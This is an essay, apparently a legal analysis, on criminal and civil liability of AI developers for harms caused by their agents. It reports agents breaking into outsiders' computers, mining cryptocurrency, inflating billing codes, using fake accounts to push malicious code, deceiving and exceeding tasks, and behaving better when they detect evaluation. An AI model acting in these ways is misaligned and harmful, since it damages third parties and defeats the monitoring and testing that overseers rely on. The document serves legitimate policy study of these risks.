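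Sachoulidou allows one exception, for a person with a legal duty to monitor how a system learns and to stop it if it becomes dangerous. The exception applies only if that person has real control over events, and Uber's safety driver, for example, arguably had only partial control.

Unpredictability is usually an excuse for crimes that require knowledge or intent, but it is less clear that it excuses crimes of recklessness or negligence. A 2025 Mondaq article for practising lawyers gives the example of a hospital in financial trouble that tells an AI agent to maximise the hospital's receipts without breaking the law. After some months the agent starts inflating the billing codes on invoices to the government. American law punishes health care fraud only if someone commits it "knowingly and willfully", and no human at the hospital has done so. At worst the staff were negligent in not catching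 it.

### The reply

The usual reply is that a developer who knows it cannot bound a powerful system's behaviour is therefore aware of a risk. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane agrees that ordinary people cannot foresee harmful AI behaviour, because they expect a system that talks like a person to act like one, but she says its creators know "to expect the unexpected". She would therefore ask how responsibly each party acted on what it knew about the system's tendencies. She quotes Fowler Harper, who wrote in a 1931 treatise that people recognise danger from general experience, including hunches and common sense, and do not need to have met the same danger before.

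AI developers now have a good deal of general experience. Krook mentions an agent at Alibaba that hacked a server during its training to mine cryptocurrency, although its task did not call for this. A developer that reads about such a case still cannot predict what its own agent will do, but it can no longer claim to be unaware that an agent might break into computers.

However, if the reply rests on ignorance alone, it would also make people reckless who plainly are not. Parents cannot be sure what a new babysitter will do, and no employer can rule out that a new clerk will set fire to the office, yet nobody calls them reckless. A man who finds an old revolver, does not know whether it is loaded, points it at a friend as a joke and pulls the trigger is reckless. He could not state the odds either, but he knows what revolvers do and that people often leave them loaded. Pointing a hairdryer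 at his friend would not be reckless, even if he did not know how it worked.

A prosecutor therefore needs evidence that the system could do serious harm, that it had the access to do so, and that it or a similar system had shown a tendency towards such harm. An admission that the system is unpredictable is not enough. OpenAI had all this evidence somewhere in its files when it restarted its hacking tests in July 2026. A company that releases a program for sorting holiday photographs has no such evidence, even if its engineers cannot explain how the program works.

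### "This intrusion" or "some unauthorised act"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "harm", which the two sides use at different levels of generality. Here are four descriptions of what OpenAI might have foreseen:

- Its agents will use exposed credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers.
- Its agents will break into some outsider's computer.
- Its agents will do something unauthorised.
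- Something will go wrong.

OpenAI surely did not foresee the first, but any company would admit that it foresaw the last. If lawyers could choose the description freely, they could get almost anyone convicted or acquitted.

The definition of the offence largely determines how specifically the risk must be described. Under the Model Penal Code, the defendant must be aware of a risk that a "material element" of the offence exists or will result from his conduct. For manslaughter, that element is the death of a human being. For an offence of recklessly letting an agent break into computers, it would be a break-in, so the relevant risk is that the agent will break into an outsider's computer. The risk that it will break into a particular outsider's computer is more specific than the offence requires. The risk that it will do something unauthorised is too general, because an agent can do that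 without breaking into anything that belongs to an outsider, for example by reading a file on its own company's network.

Courts have disagreed about how much more the prosecution must show when the defendant foresaw the kind of harm but not how it would happen. Two American cases about workplaces and nightclubs represent the extremes.

Barnett Welansky owned the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub where almost 500 people died in a fire in November 1942. Some of the emergency exits were locked or hidden. Welansky was in hospital that night and could not have known that a fire would break out near a busboy who had lit a match to change a light bulb. The highest court of Massachusetts upheld his manslaughter convictions in 1944. In its view, the prosecution did not have to prove how the fire had started. It was enough that Welansky had disregarded his customers' safety in the event of fire from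 any cause.

In 1976 an explosion at a Warner-Lambert chewing-gum factory in New York killed six workers. An insurance inspector had warned the company that dust from a powder it used could explode. Prosecutors charged the company and several of its managers with manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide, but New York's highest court dismissed the charges in 1980. The defendants knew of a general risk of explosion, but the prosecution also had to show that they could have foreseen what set this one off, and its experts could only offer theories about that.

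A court that applied *Warner-Lambert* to AI would acquit nearly every developer, because engineers can seldom say exactly what triggered a model's behaviour, even afterwards. *Welansky* seems the better guide. The locked exits in that case were dangerous however a fire began, just as an open internet connection is dangerous whatever leads an agent to misuse it. If the missing precaution would have worked against many different triggers, it is hard to see why the prosecution should have to identify one. That requirement is fairer where the defendant could have prevented the harm only by knowing what would cause it.

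The Model Penal Code's rule on causation is closer to *Welansky*, because it depends mainly on whether the harm was of the kind the defendant had risked. A developer that feared its agent would leak customers' addresses would have a good defence if the agent poisoned a reservoir instead.

### Fifty harmful acts

Suppose a developer knows, from long experience with earlier versions, that its agent does something harmful once in 100,000 runs. The developer releases the agent, and customers run it 5 million times in a year. The expected number of harmful acts is 5,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 50. If the runs are independent, the actual number will probably fall between about 36 and 64, and the chance of none is negligible.

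The risk the developer took depends on how the harm is described. In the table, one in ten harmful acts is a break-in to an outsider's computer, and one in 500 kills somebody.

| Harm | Chance per run | Expected number in 5 million runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful act | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | Practically certain |
| A break-in | 1 in 1 million | 5 | 99.3% |
| A death | 1 in 50 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |

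In a manslaughter trial, the jury would have to decide whether the developer was aware of a substantial risk of death. The risk is one in 50 million per run, which is less than people accept in many ordinary journeys. But it is almost one in ten over the whole release, which few people would call insubstantial.

The developer will object that adding up the risks in this way would also make it guilty of *knowingly* causing the break-ins, since it was practically certain they would happen. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the American law professor Kenneth Simons distinguishes knowing that a particular act will hurt somebody from statistical knowledge, which is knowing that a long series of acts, each with a small risk, will eventually hurt somebody. A firm planning a large building project may be almost certain that a worker will be seriously injured before it is finished,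 just as a crane operator is when he swings a girder into a group of workers. Simons argues that people in the firm's position are usually much less culpable than the operator, and often not culpable at all.

Simons's distinction is a good reason not to convict the developer of *knowingly* causing fifty harmful acts. The developer might go further and argue that if many small risks do not add up to knowledge, they should not add up to a substantial risk either. The developer could add that benefits accumulate along with risks, so if the benefit of one run justifies its risk, the benefits of 5 million runs justify their combined risk.

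This argument is right about the balance of benefits and risks but overlooks the cost of precautions. A safeguard might cost $1 million to build and prevent half of the harmful acts, each of which does $200,000 of damage on average. For a single run, it would reduce the expected damage by one dollar, and nobody would build it. Over the whole release, it would prevent 25 harmful acts and $5 million of damage, so leaving it out looks careless. Developers choose their safeguards once for a release, so a jury should judge that choice by what the whole release was likely to do.

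If only 5,000 people had run the same agent once each, the chance of any harmful act would have been about 5 per cent. The developer's risk therefore becomes more substantial as its product becomes more popular. This may seem unfair, but a popular product exposes more people to danger and brings in more money for safeguards. The prosecution must still prove the other elements of recklessness.

Treating the runs as independent is a simplification. All copies of a model share the same faults, so harmful acts may cluster when many customers ask for the same thing. Clustering does not change the expected number of harmful acts, but it makes years with very few or very many of them more likely.

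The developer's legal position also weakens the longer the agent runs. At a steady rate, fifty harmful acts in a year means roughly one a week, so after two months the developer's logs should contain about eight. From then on, the company has seen this agent do harm and is no longer relying on statistics about earlier versions. Its repeated decisions to keep the agent running may be easier to prosecute than the original release.

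### When the rate is unknown

Developers of new systems seldom know how often those systems will behave harmfully. Testing can narrow the range of possible rates, but behaviour the engineers did not think to test for could occur with any frequency. Can a company be aware of a *substantial* risk if it has no idea how large the risk is?

A developer can have a view of the risk without knowing the rate. Suppose the engineers think there is a one in ten chance that their agent has the fault described above, and that it is otherwise harmless. The company will then get about fifty harmful acts if the agent has the fault and none if it does not, so the expected number is five, although five is a very unlikely outcome. The company has taken a 10 per cent chance of about fifty harmful acts, and not knowing whether the agent has the fault does not make that chance any smaller. The man with the revolver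 was in the same position, because the gun was either loaded or not.

Real engineers do not write down "one chance in ten", but the law does not require a figure, so a prosecutor does not have to invent one for them. The California Supreme Court refused to make Knoller's guilt depend on whether she had worked out the odds, and the English test requires awareness of a risk, but not a risk of any particular size. The Model Penal Code is less clear, because its wording leaves open whether a defendant must realise that the risk is substantial or only that it exists.

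A prosecutor would look for evidence of how large the company's staff thought the risk was. Someone may have asked for the release to be delayed, or an insurer may have refused cover after reading the test results. The company may have bought extra monitoring for this agent and no other. If there is no such evidence, and nobody at the company had formed any view of the danger, the charge would have to be negligence.

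### Who decides whether the risk was worth it

Under the Model Penal Code, the jury decides whether a risk was justified by asking how a law-abiding person would have weighed it. A company can therefore be reckless even if it honestly believes that its product's benefits justify a few deaths.

AI developers tend to claim very large benefits. Krook considers the argument that AI agents are useful enough to outweigh even large risks, for instance because they might help cure cancer. He objects that our legal system does not often accept that the end justifies the means. He also thinks it is dangerous to trust developers to predict the benefits accurately when their lawyers will say that the harms were impossible to predict.

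The second objection is good, but the first is weaker, because the law allows many useful activities that kill people, such as driving. A better answer is that the argument counts the wrong benefits. Krook refers to the formula P × L > B, where P is the probability of a loss, L is its size and B, as he describes it, is the expected utility of the conduct. But when the American judge Learned Hand introduced the formula in a 1947 case about a drifting barge, B stood for the burden of taking adequate precautions. On that reading, the jury would compare the expected loss from a break-in with the burden of closing the sandbox's internet connection, or of releasing the agent three months later, rather than with the value of a possible cure for cancer. Likewise, an ambulance service has to replace bald tyres even though it saves lives.

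Continental lawyers discuss the same issue as "permissible risk". According to Sachoulidou, this doctrine allows the danger that remains after everyone has taken proper care, in return for the activity's benefits. The permission comes from the law, not from the company, and the company loses it if it falls behind the state of the art. Lawmakers should also reconsider the permission if the precautions prove less reliable than people believed. Sachoulidou thinks the threshold is particularly hard to set for AI because people are not yet as used to its risks as they are to those of cars.

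Technical standards may eventually define the threshold for developers, and complying with them would help a defendant. But Sachoulidou notes that industry helps to write these standards and may care more about its own costs than about other people's safety. English civil law partly guards against this. Krook explains that a professional who follows an accepted practice is normally not negligent, but the practice has to withstand logical scrutiny. A developer who never reads its agents' logs therefore cannot show that this is reasonable merely by showing that the rest of the industry does the same.

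### Competition and worse rivals

A developer may also argue that it had no real choice, because if it had waited, a less careful rival would have released a more dangerous system. Companies probably believe this about their rivals, and one of them may be right.

The argument depends partly on how the rival responds to the release. Suppose the rival's system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in the coming year, and the developer's has a 1 per cent chance. If the rival gives up because of the developer's release, the danger falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If both companies release their systems, it rises to almost 3 per cent. The second outcome seems much more common, since AI companies do not usually withdraw from the market when a competitor launches something safer. A developer that relies on this defence should have to give some reason to think its release would replace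 the rival's.

The general defence of necessity would help a developer very little. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code provides a defence for a person who breaks the law to avoid a greater evil. But he cannot use it against a charge of recklessness if he was reckless in bringing about the situation or in judging that his conduct was necessary, and the same rule applies to negligence. A company that has spent years racing its rivals may find it hard to deny that it helped create the race. The English equivalent generally requires a threat of death or serious injury, so a loss of market share would not be enough.

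Commercial pressure alone justifies even less. H, the driver who killed a man on the Kurfürstendamm, was also under competitive pressure. He was racing N, and either driver would have lost by braking, but that did not justify continuing.

A better version of the argument is that a company may need to run a risky hacking test quickly because criminals will soon have similarly capable tools, and the results may help hospitals and banks protect themselves. A jury could accept this as a reason for running the test, although it would not explain why the company left the sandbox open.

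### What public warnings prove

The heads of several AI companies have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Krook thinks that in doing so they have "publicly admitted" that the harms outweigh any benefits. A prosecutor would want to read their statements to the jury, and American rules of evidence would generally allow it, since a party's own statements can be used against it.

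Krook's conclusion goes too far. An executive can say that a disaster is possible without thinking it likely enough to outweigh the benefits, and many of these executives gave their warnings as part of a case for developing AI carefully themselves. A warning about AI in general is also little evidence about the risk of a particular release. The chairman of an airline may know that some aircraft will crash but have no reason to ground a particular flight.

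A developer's warning about the dangers of AI proves that the speaker had thought about them. It would badly damage a defence that the company had never imagined an AI system could act against its developer's wishes. More specific warnings are stronger evidence of awareness. A published report that the model now on sale sometimes gets round its restrictions is much stronger evidence than an open letter about the fate of humanity, and an internal email asking for more time to fix the fault is stronger still.

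Prosecutors should also be careful about using a company's public warnings as evidence against it. If every honest statement about danger is used this way, executives will stop making them, and the public will hear only reassurances. In the L'Aquila earthquake case, the courts acquitted the scientists who had described the uncertainty fairly and convicted the official who had denied the danger. A court that treated a warning as proof of guilt would instead punish candour. A warning should count against a company only if the company then failed to take the precautions the warning called for.

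### Fair notice and blame without awareness

Even if a prosecutor can answer the argument from foresight, using criminal law here may be unwise. One worry is fair notice. People should be able to find out what is criminal before they do it, and nobody has settled what reasonable care in releasing an AI agent involves. Sachoulidou points out that few binding rules or standards on the subject exist yet. A company might do what every competitor does, and a jury might later find that this was grossly careless.

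In *Nash* (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint about vagueness and allowed a loosely worded competition law to be used in criminal cases. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that a man's fate often depends in law on his correctly estimating a matter of degree. A reckless defendant also has some notice, because a person who is aware of a serious and unnecessary danger to others can hardly be surprised that the law prohibits creating it. Lack of notice is a more serious concern for negligence, because a negligent defendant was not aware of the danger. A new offence should therefore come with guidance on precautions, or apply only to gross departures from what competent developers already do.

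A deeper objection is that it is wrong to punish anyone for what he did not notice. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic answer in a 1961 essay. Hart thought that blame depends on whether a person had the capacity and a fair opportunity to act differently. A roofer who throws tiles into a busy street without looking down can be blamed, even though he was not thinking of the people below, because he was able to look. Hart would therefore have a court ask whether the defendant failed to take precautions that any reasonable person would have taken, and whether he could have taken them, given his own abilities. If he could not, he should not be punished.

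Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan reject this in *Crime and Culpability* (2009). In their view, the roofer could have looked only if something had prompted him to, and at that moment nothing did. He did not choose to endanger anyone. They would punish recklessness but not negligence.

Their objection has some force when the defendant is a tired roofer, or a junior engineer who misses one line in a log, but much less when it is a company. A person cannot decide to notice what he is overlooking, but a company can decide in advance to pay someone to look. If it doesn't, that is a choice, usually a conscious one about money or speed. A large developer also easily meets Hart's second condition, because it can examine its systems better than anyone else can. This fits Sachoulidou's view that negligence should depend on what the particular defendant could foresee. It also suggests that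 courts should expect far more from the company that trained a model than from its customers.

Prison for individual managers is harder to defend. According to Mondaq, American courts have generally held that due process forbids imprisonment without "some form of personal blameworthiness", and a responsible relation to the wrong is not enough by itself. An Iowa court went further, allowing criminal liability for someone else's act only if the penalty is slight, the conviction carries no damaging stigma and the defendant was at least negligent. The three-month sentences in *DeCoster* are in some tension with these decisions, but the judge in that case had found much to blame the two men for.

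### Paying instead of punishing

Many people who accept all this would still prefer civil liability. In 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposed that anyone who deploys a model should be criminally liable for its actions as if they were his own. One commenter answered that if his dog bites someone, it is reasonable to make him pay for the stitches, but "frankly deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. Another repeatedly asked for one example where existing remedies, including civil ones, would be inadequate and a new criminal rule would help.

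The author replied that courts rarely send chief executives to prison, and that the aim was to make companies invest in safeguards by fining them. This is a large concession, because a fine for harm caused without fault differs from damages mainly in that the money goes to the state instead of the victim.

One of the two main civil alternatives that legal scholars have worked out is strict liability, under which even careful developers pay. Gabriel Weil argues for it in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. He is particularly concerned about disasters so large that no company or insurer could pay for them, because the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a company from risking one. He would therefore collect the money earlier, by adding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. For example, suppose small accidents are 100 times as likely as a disaster that would cost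 $100 billion more than the company could pay. Punitive damages of $1 billion for each small accident would then make the company's expected payments equal to the expected harm.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to strict liability, mainly because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. In the example of the agent with fifty harmful acts, 25 remain after the developer builds the $1 million safeguard, and these cost their victims $5 million. The developer pays that sum under strict liability but pays nothing under negligence, because it has taken reasonable care. If the release earns the developer $4 million and is worth another $20 million to users, society would be $18 million better off with the agent released. The developer would release it under negligence but not under strict liability, where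 it would lose $2 million.

The victims might reply that they should not have to subsidise everyone else's gains. That is a strong point in favour of strict liability, and a developer able to charge its users more could compensate the victims. Negligence also requires victims to show what the developer did wrong, which is difficult when the evidence is inside the company. To address this, Ramakrishnan would borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from the law on defective products. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Hugging Face, for example, would not have to identify the safeguard that OpenAI had left out. Ramakrishnan would also let victims recover for economic or emotional harm in such cases, which ordinary negligence law often refuses.

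Mondaq adds that some civil statutes already double or triple the damages, which may deter a company as effectively as a fine. On the evidence so far, civil liability is the better tool for most harm by AI agents. It compensates the victim, requires less proof, and does not make anyone a criminal for an accident. Criminal penalties could also deter useful work more than damages do, because engineers may decide that a salary is not worth the risk of prison. Sachoulidou raises a similar concern about a new endangerment offence for releasing a self-learning system without sufficient safeguards. Prosecutors would not have to prove causation, but the offence might discourage the learning that makes such systems useful.

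Damages do not work in every case, however. A small developer with no assets or insurance cannot pay them, and one commenter on the forum post predicted that people would set up shell companies to avoid paying. A very rich developer may treat damages as a cost of being first. A near miss may leave nobody with a loss to sue for, even if the company knew it was risking people's lives. In these cases, a personal conviction may be the only threat the decision-maker takes seriously. These cases answer the commenter's challenge, but only for people who were aware of the danger or grossly careless about it, and they do not support criminal liability without fault.

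Ramakrishnan does not think lawsuits alone can control the risk either. The threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their systems, and the public depends heavily on developers to do both. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check, before anything goes wrong, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks properly.

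## How criminal liability would change testing

Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of damages discourages developers from investigating their systems. The worry is greater for crimes of recklessness, because a developer is reckless only if it is aware of the risk, and a test that finds a danger is strong evidence of awareness. The prosecutor in the Pinto case wanted to use Ford's crash-test files against it, and Ford would not have had those files if it had never crashed a prototype.

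### The reward for not looking

Suppose a company is about to release an agent for hospitals, and its engineers think there is a one in five chance that the agent has a dangerous fault. A test that would certainly reveal the fault costs $2 million. Repairing the fault would delay the release and cost $50 million. Testing therefore costs 2 + (0.2 × 50) = $12 million on average. If the company does not test and the fault is there, the agent has an even chance of killing a patient within a year, so the overall chance of a death is one in ten.

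Strictly speaking, the company is already aware of a substantial risk and would be reckless to release the agent untested. But without a test report, there may be no written record of that awareness, since nobody has to write down a suspicion. If the company can persuade a jury that nobody thought of the fault, a pure recklessness rule lets it save $12 million by not testing.

A rule that also convicts companies that did not test makes testing worthwhile only if the expected penalty for a death is more than 12 ÷ 0.1 = $120 million. If prosecutors win one case in four, the penalty has to be $480 million, which is close to the maximum fine in Boeing's fraud case and 16,000 times the maximum that Ford faced in Indiana. Civil damages, lost customers and the possibility of prison for managers would all lower the fine needed, but lowering the mental state required for conviction is still not enough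 if the penalty is trivial.

### Wilful blindness

Courts have long treated people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, a rule known as wilful blindness. The modern American statement of the rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a civil case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then asked an American patent lawyer to confirm that it could sell its version, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*.

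SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew of the patent infringement. The Court held that wilful blindness was enough. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the Court took this test from criminal cases in the federal appeal courts. The Court rejected the lower court's looser test of deliberate indifference to a known risk.

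A manager meets both requirements if he cancels a test because an engineer has warned him that the agent will almost certainly fail it. On the facts so far, the hospital company meets neither, because one in five is not a high probability and simply not running a test is hardly a deliberate action to avoid the result.

Wilful blindness also adds nothing to a charge of recklessness, because anyone who believes that a dangerous fault is highly probable is already aware of a substantial risk. The doctrine helps prosecutors only where the offence requires knowledge, and it does not cover a company that is merely incurious.

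### Negligence and due diligence

Criminal negligence depends on what a company should have been aware of. A company that failed to test its agent may therefore be guilty if a reasonable developer would have tested it and found the fault, provided that the failure was a gross departure from ordinary care. The English law of manslaughter is weaker here, because under *Rose*, a case about an optometrist, a developer could still gain by skipping the test.

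A due diligence defence does the most to remove the reward for not testing. The company has to prove that it took reasonable care, and a company that ran no tests has no evidence of that. Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence relies on this. The table assumes that a fault in the agent killed someone and that the risk was unjustified.

| What the company did | Offence requiring knowledge of the fault | Recklessness | Criminal negligence | Offence with a due diligence defence |
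|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested well and found nothing | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Found the fault and released the agent anyway | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Thought the fault highly likely and cancelled the test | Guilty, through wilful blindness | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Had some suspicion and ran no test | Not guilty | Guilty if prosecutors can prove the suspicion | Guilty if the omission was gross | Guilty |
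| Never thought about it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if the omission was gross | Guilty |

A weakness of the defence is that a company can satisfy a jury with tests that were never likely to find anything. It therefore matters a great deal how strongly a clean result indicates that the system is safe.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose the hospital company runs its agent 3,000 times and sees no harmful act. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate of harmful acts after *n* clean runs is roughly 3/*n*, which here is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 in 100 tests of this size would have shown a harmful act.

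The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But the agent that did something harmful once in 100,000 runs, and so produced about fifty harmful acts in a year of 5 million runs, would pass this test 97 times out of 100. The test result by itself is consistent with as many as 5,000 harmful acts a year. To lower that limit to one expected harmful act in 5 million runs, the company would need about 15 million clean runs, three times as many as its customers make in a year.

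One failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the ceiling only to about 1 in 630. It would also create a floor. At the same level of confidence, the true rate would be at least about 1 in 58,000, or some 85 harmful acts a year. The floor matters more in court because the company could no longer honestly say, as it could after a clean test, that it does not know whether its agent ever does harm.

Larger tests help, but they can still miss rare behaviour. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way of predicting a model's behaviour by simulating its release. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), the study used about 1.3 million conversations and could not detect behaviour rarer than roughly 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that rate would occur almost 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages a day.

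A jury should therefore compare how much testing was done with how widely the system was released and the worst harm it could cause. Three thousand test runs without a failure may be ample for a program that drafts letters for one office, but they are poor evidence of care for an agent that will set drug doses in every hospital in the country.

### When the system can tell that it is being tested

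The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in testing as in use, which is doubtful for current models. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied how often models covertly pursue aims of their own. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that special training cut the rate from around 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced the bad behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

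Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 of the 3,000 runs then provide evidence about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound for that behaviour is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, even a million clean runs would provide no evidence about that behaviour.

Experts can disagree about what the same test results show. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they detected the evaluation.

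A company that knows its model can recognise tests cannot rely on a clean result in good faith unless it has allowed for this, for example by checking how the model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. This candid disclosure would make it hard for Anthropic to argue in court that it had never considered the problem.

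### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In the same risk report, Anthropic argues that the danger of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer does not want) was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

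The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

The review would help the defence against a charge of recklessness over a July model. An outside expert had looked at the evidence and thought the risk low, and under *Rudling* being unable to rule something out does not amount to a serious risk of death. But the review would help the prosecution if the charge were negligence over a later, more capable model, because Anthropic now knows that a competent outsider thinks its methods might miss a serious problem. The vet's letter played a similar role in Knoller's case.

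Claims that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited are also becoming harder to check. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on what the model could do. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own task-based tests of automated research have become too easy to be informative. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March, it relied partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a model already on sale, but it comes too late to justify the decision to sell it.

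Outsiders often have to take such conclusions partly on trust. METR had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A criminal court could order Anthropic to produce that evidence.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI acted against its commercial interest when it decided, because of test results, not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, announced on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security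 concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers raised the concerns, and that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks.

If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and it had hurt someone, those results would have been strong evidence of awareness, though a prosecutor would still have needed to show that the deception put people in danger. OpenAI shelved the model, which spared its customers and the public that risk. Under a pure recklessness rule, a rival that released a similar model without running the tests would have been in a better legal position than OpenAI would have been if it had released Astra.

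Shelving the model does not remove the risk if staff keep using it inside the company, where the attack on Hugging Face began. Jain seems to accept this, saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe during internal work as well as after release. The results would also be a warning about any later model trained in a similar way, at least until OpenAI had tested it for the same faults.

OpenAI did all this even though no existing offence covered the case. It was also under heavy pressure after the July attack, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The decision is good evidence that a developer can act on its tests, but weak evidence of what a developer would do without outside scrutiny.

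### What a reasonable developer would do

A jury deciding whether a developer took proper care will want to know what a careful developer does. The incidents of 2026 suggest six duties for developers.

Testing should come before serious internal use as well as before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited use by staff, in ways its existing tests had not covered. Because it had started with only a few users, the company was able to pause access, turn the failures into new tests and add monitoring before letting some staff use the model again.

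The developer also has to contain the test. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment through a flaw in the containment. Since that paper was published, it would be hard to call such an escape unforeseeable. OpenAI has tightened its rules since July 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company now trains models without an internet connection and halts the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI monitors all internal use involving tools, because isolation alone could not contain its most capable models.

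This duty would fall on outside testers too. The UK institute was running the test in which Mythos 5 approached the real developer, and had deliberately given the model internet access. An outside partner had built the environments from which Anthropic's other models reached strangers' computers. If everyone who runs a test could be prosecuted, small evaluation groups may stop doing the most dangerous tests, which are often the most useful. A statute should specify which party is responsible for containment.

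Monitoring has to happen while the system is running. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records, and that the company found a fourth break-in, dating from January, while preparing material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Such a search is creditable, and a pure recklessness rule would discourage it, but it came seven months after the January break-in, too late to help the victim.

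Under criminal liability, developers would have to act on the warnings they get. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company says it had described both traits in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' behaviour. A prosecutor would ask what the company had changed about its hacking tests since then.

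Someone with authority should sign a statement that they have read the warnings and accept the remaining risk. This would deal with cases like the hospital example, in which a tester, a salesman and a manager each know too little to be reckless. It would also give prosecutors someone to charge, so companies are unlikely to adopt the practice unless the law makes them.

Finally, the developer must be able to stop a test, and the staff on duty must have permission to stop it. OpenAI's new system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It would have helped little on 27 June, because OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the hacking test did not need to stop.

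### Duties already in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with revenues above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act largely follows it but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice details how they can meet them.

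| Duty | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Publish a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk; no particular tests required | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| Test before internal use | Explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state summaries of its assessments | The code covers development, but lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches internal research |
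| Contain the test | No specific rule | Protect the model against theft and misuse; no specific rule on test environments |
| Monitor | Explain how the company identifies incidents | Track serious incidents and monitor models after release |
| Report warnings | 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
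| Record who accepted the risk | Describe internal governance | The code requires the company to assign responsibility and document its decisions |
| Stop | Only if the company's own published framework says so | Under the code, do not proceed while the risk is unacceptable |

The EU code comes closest to the six duties. The American laws are mainly about disclosure. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped this prohibition.

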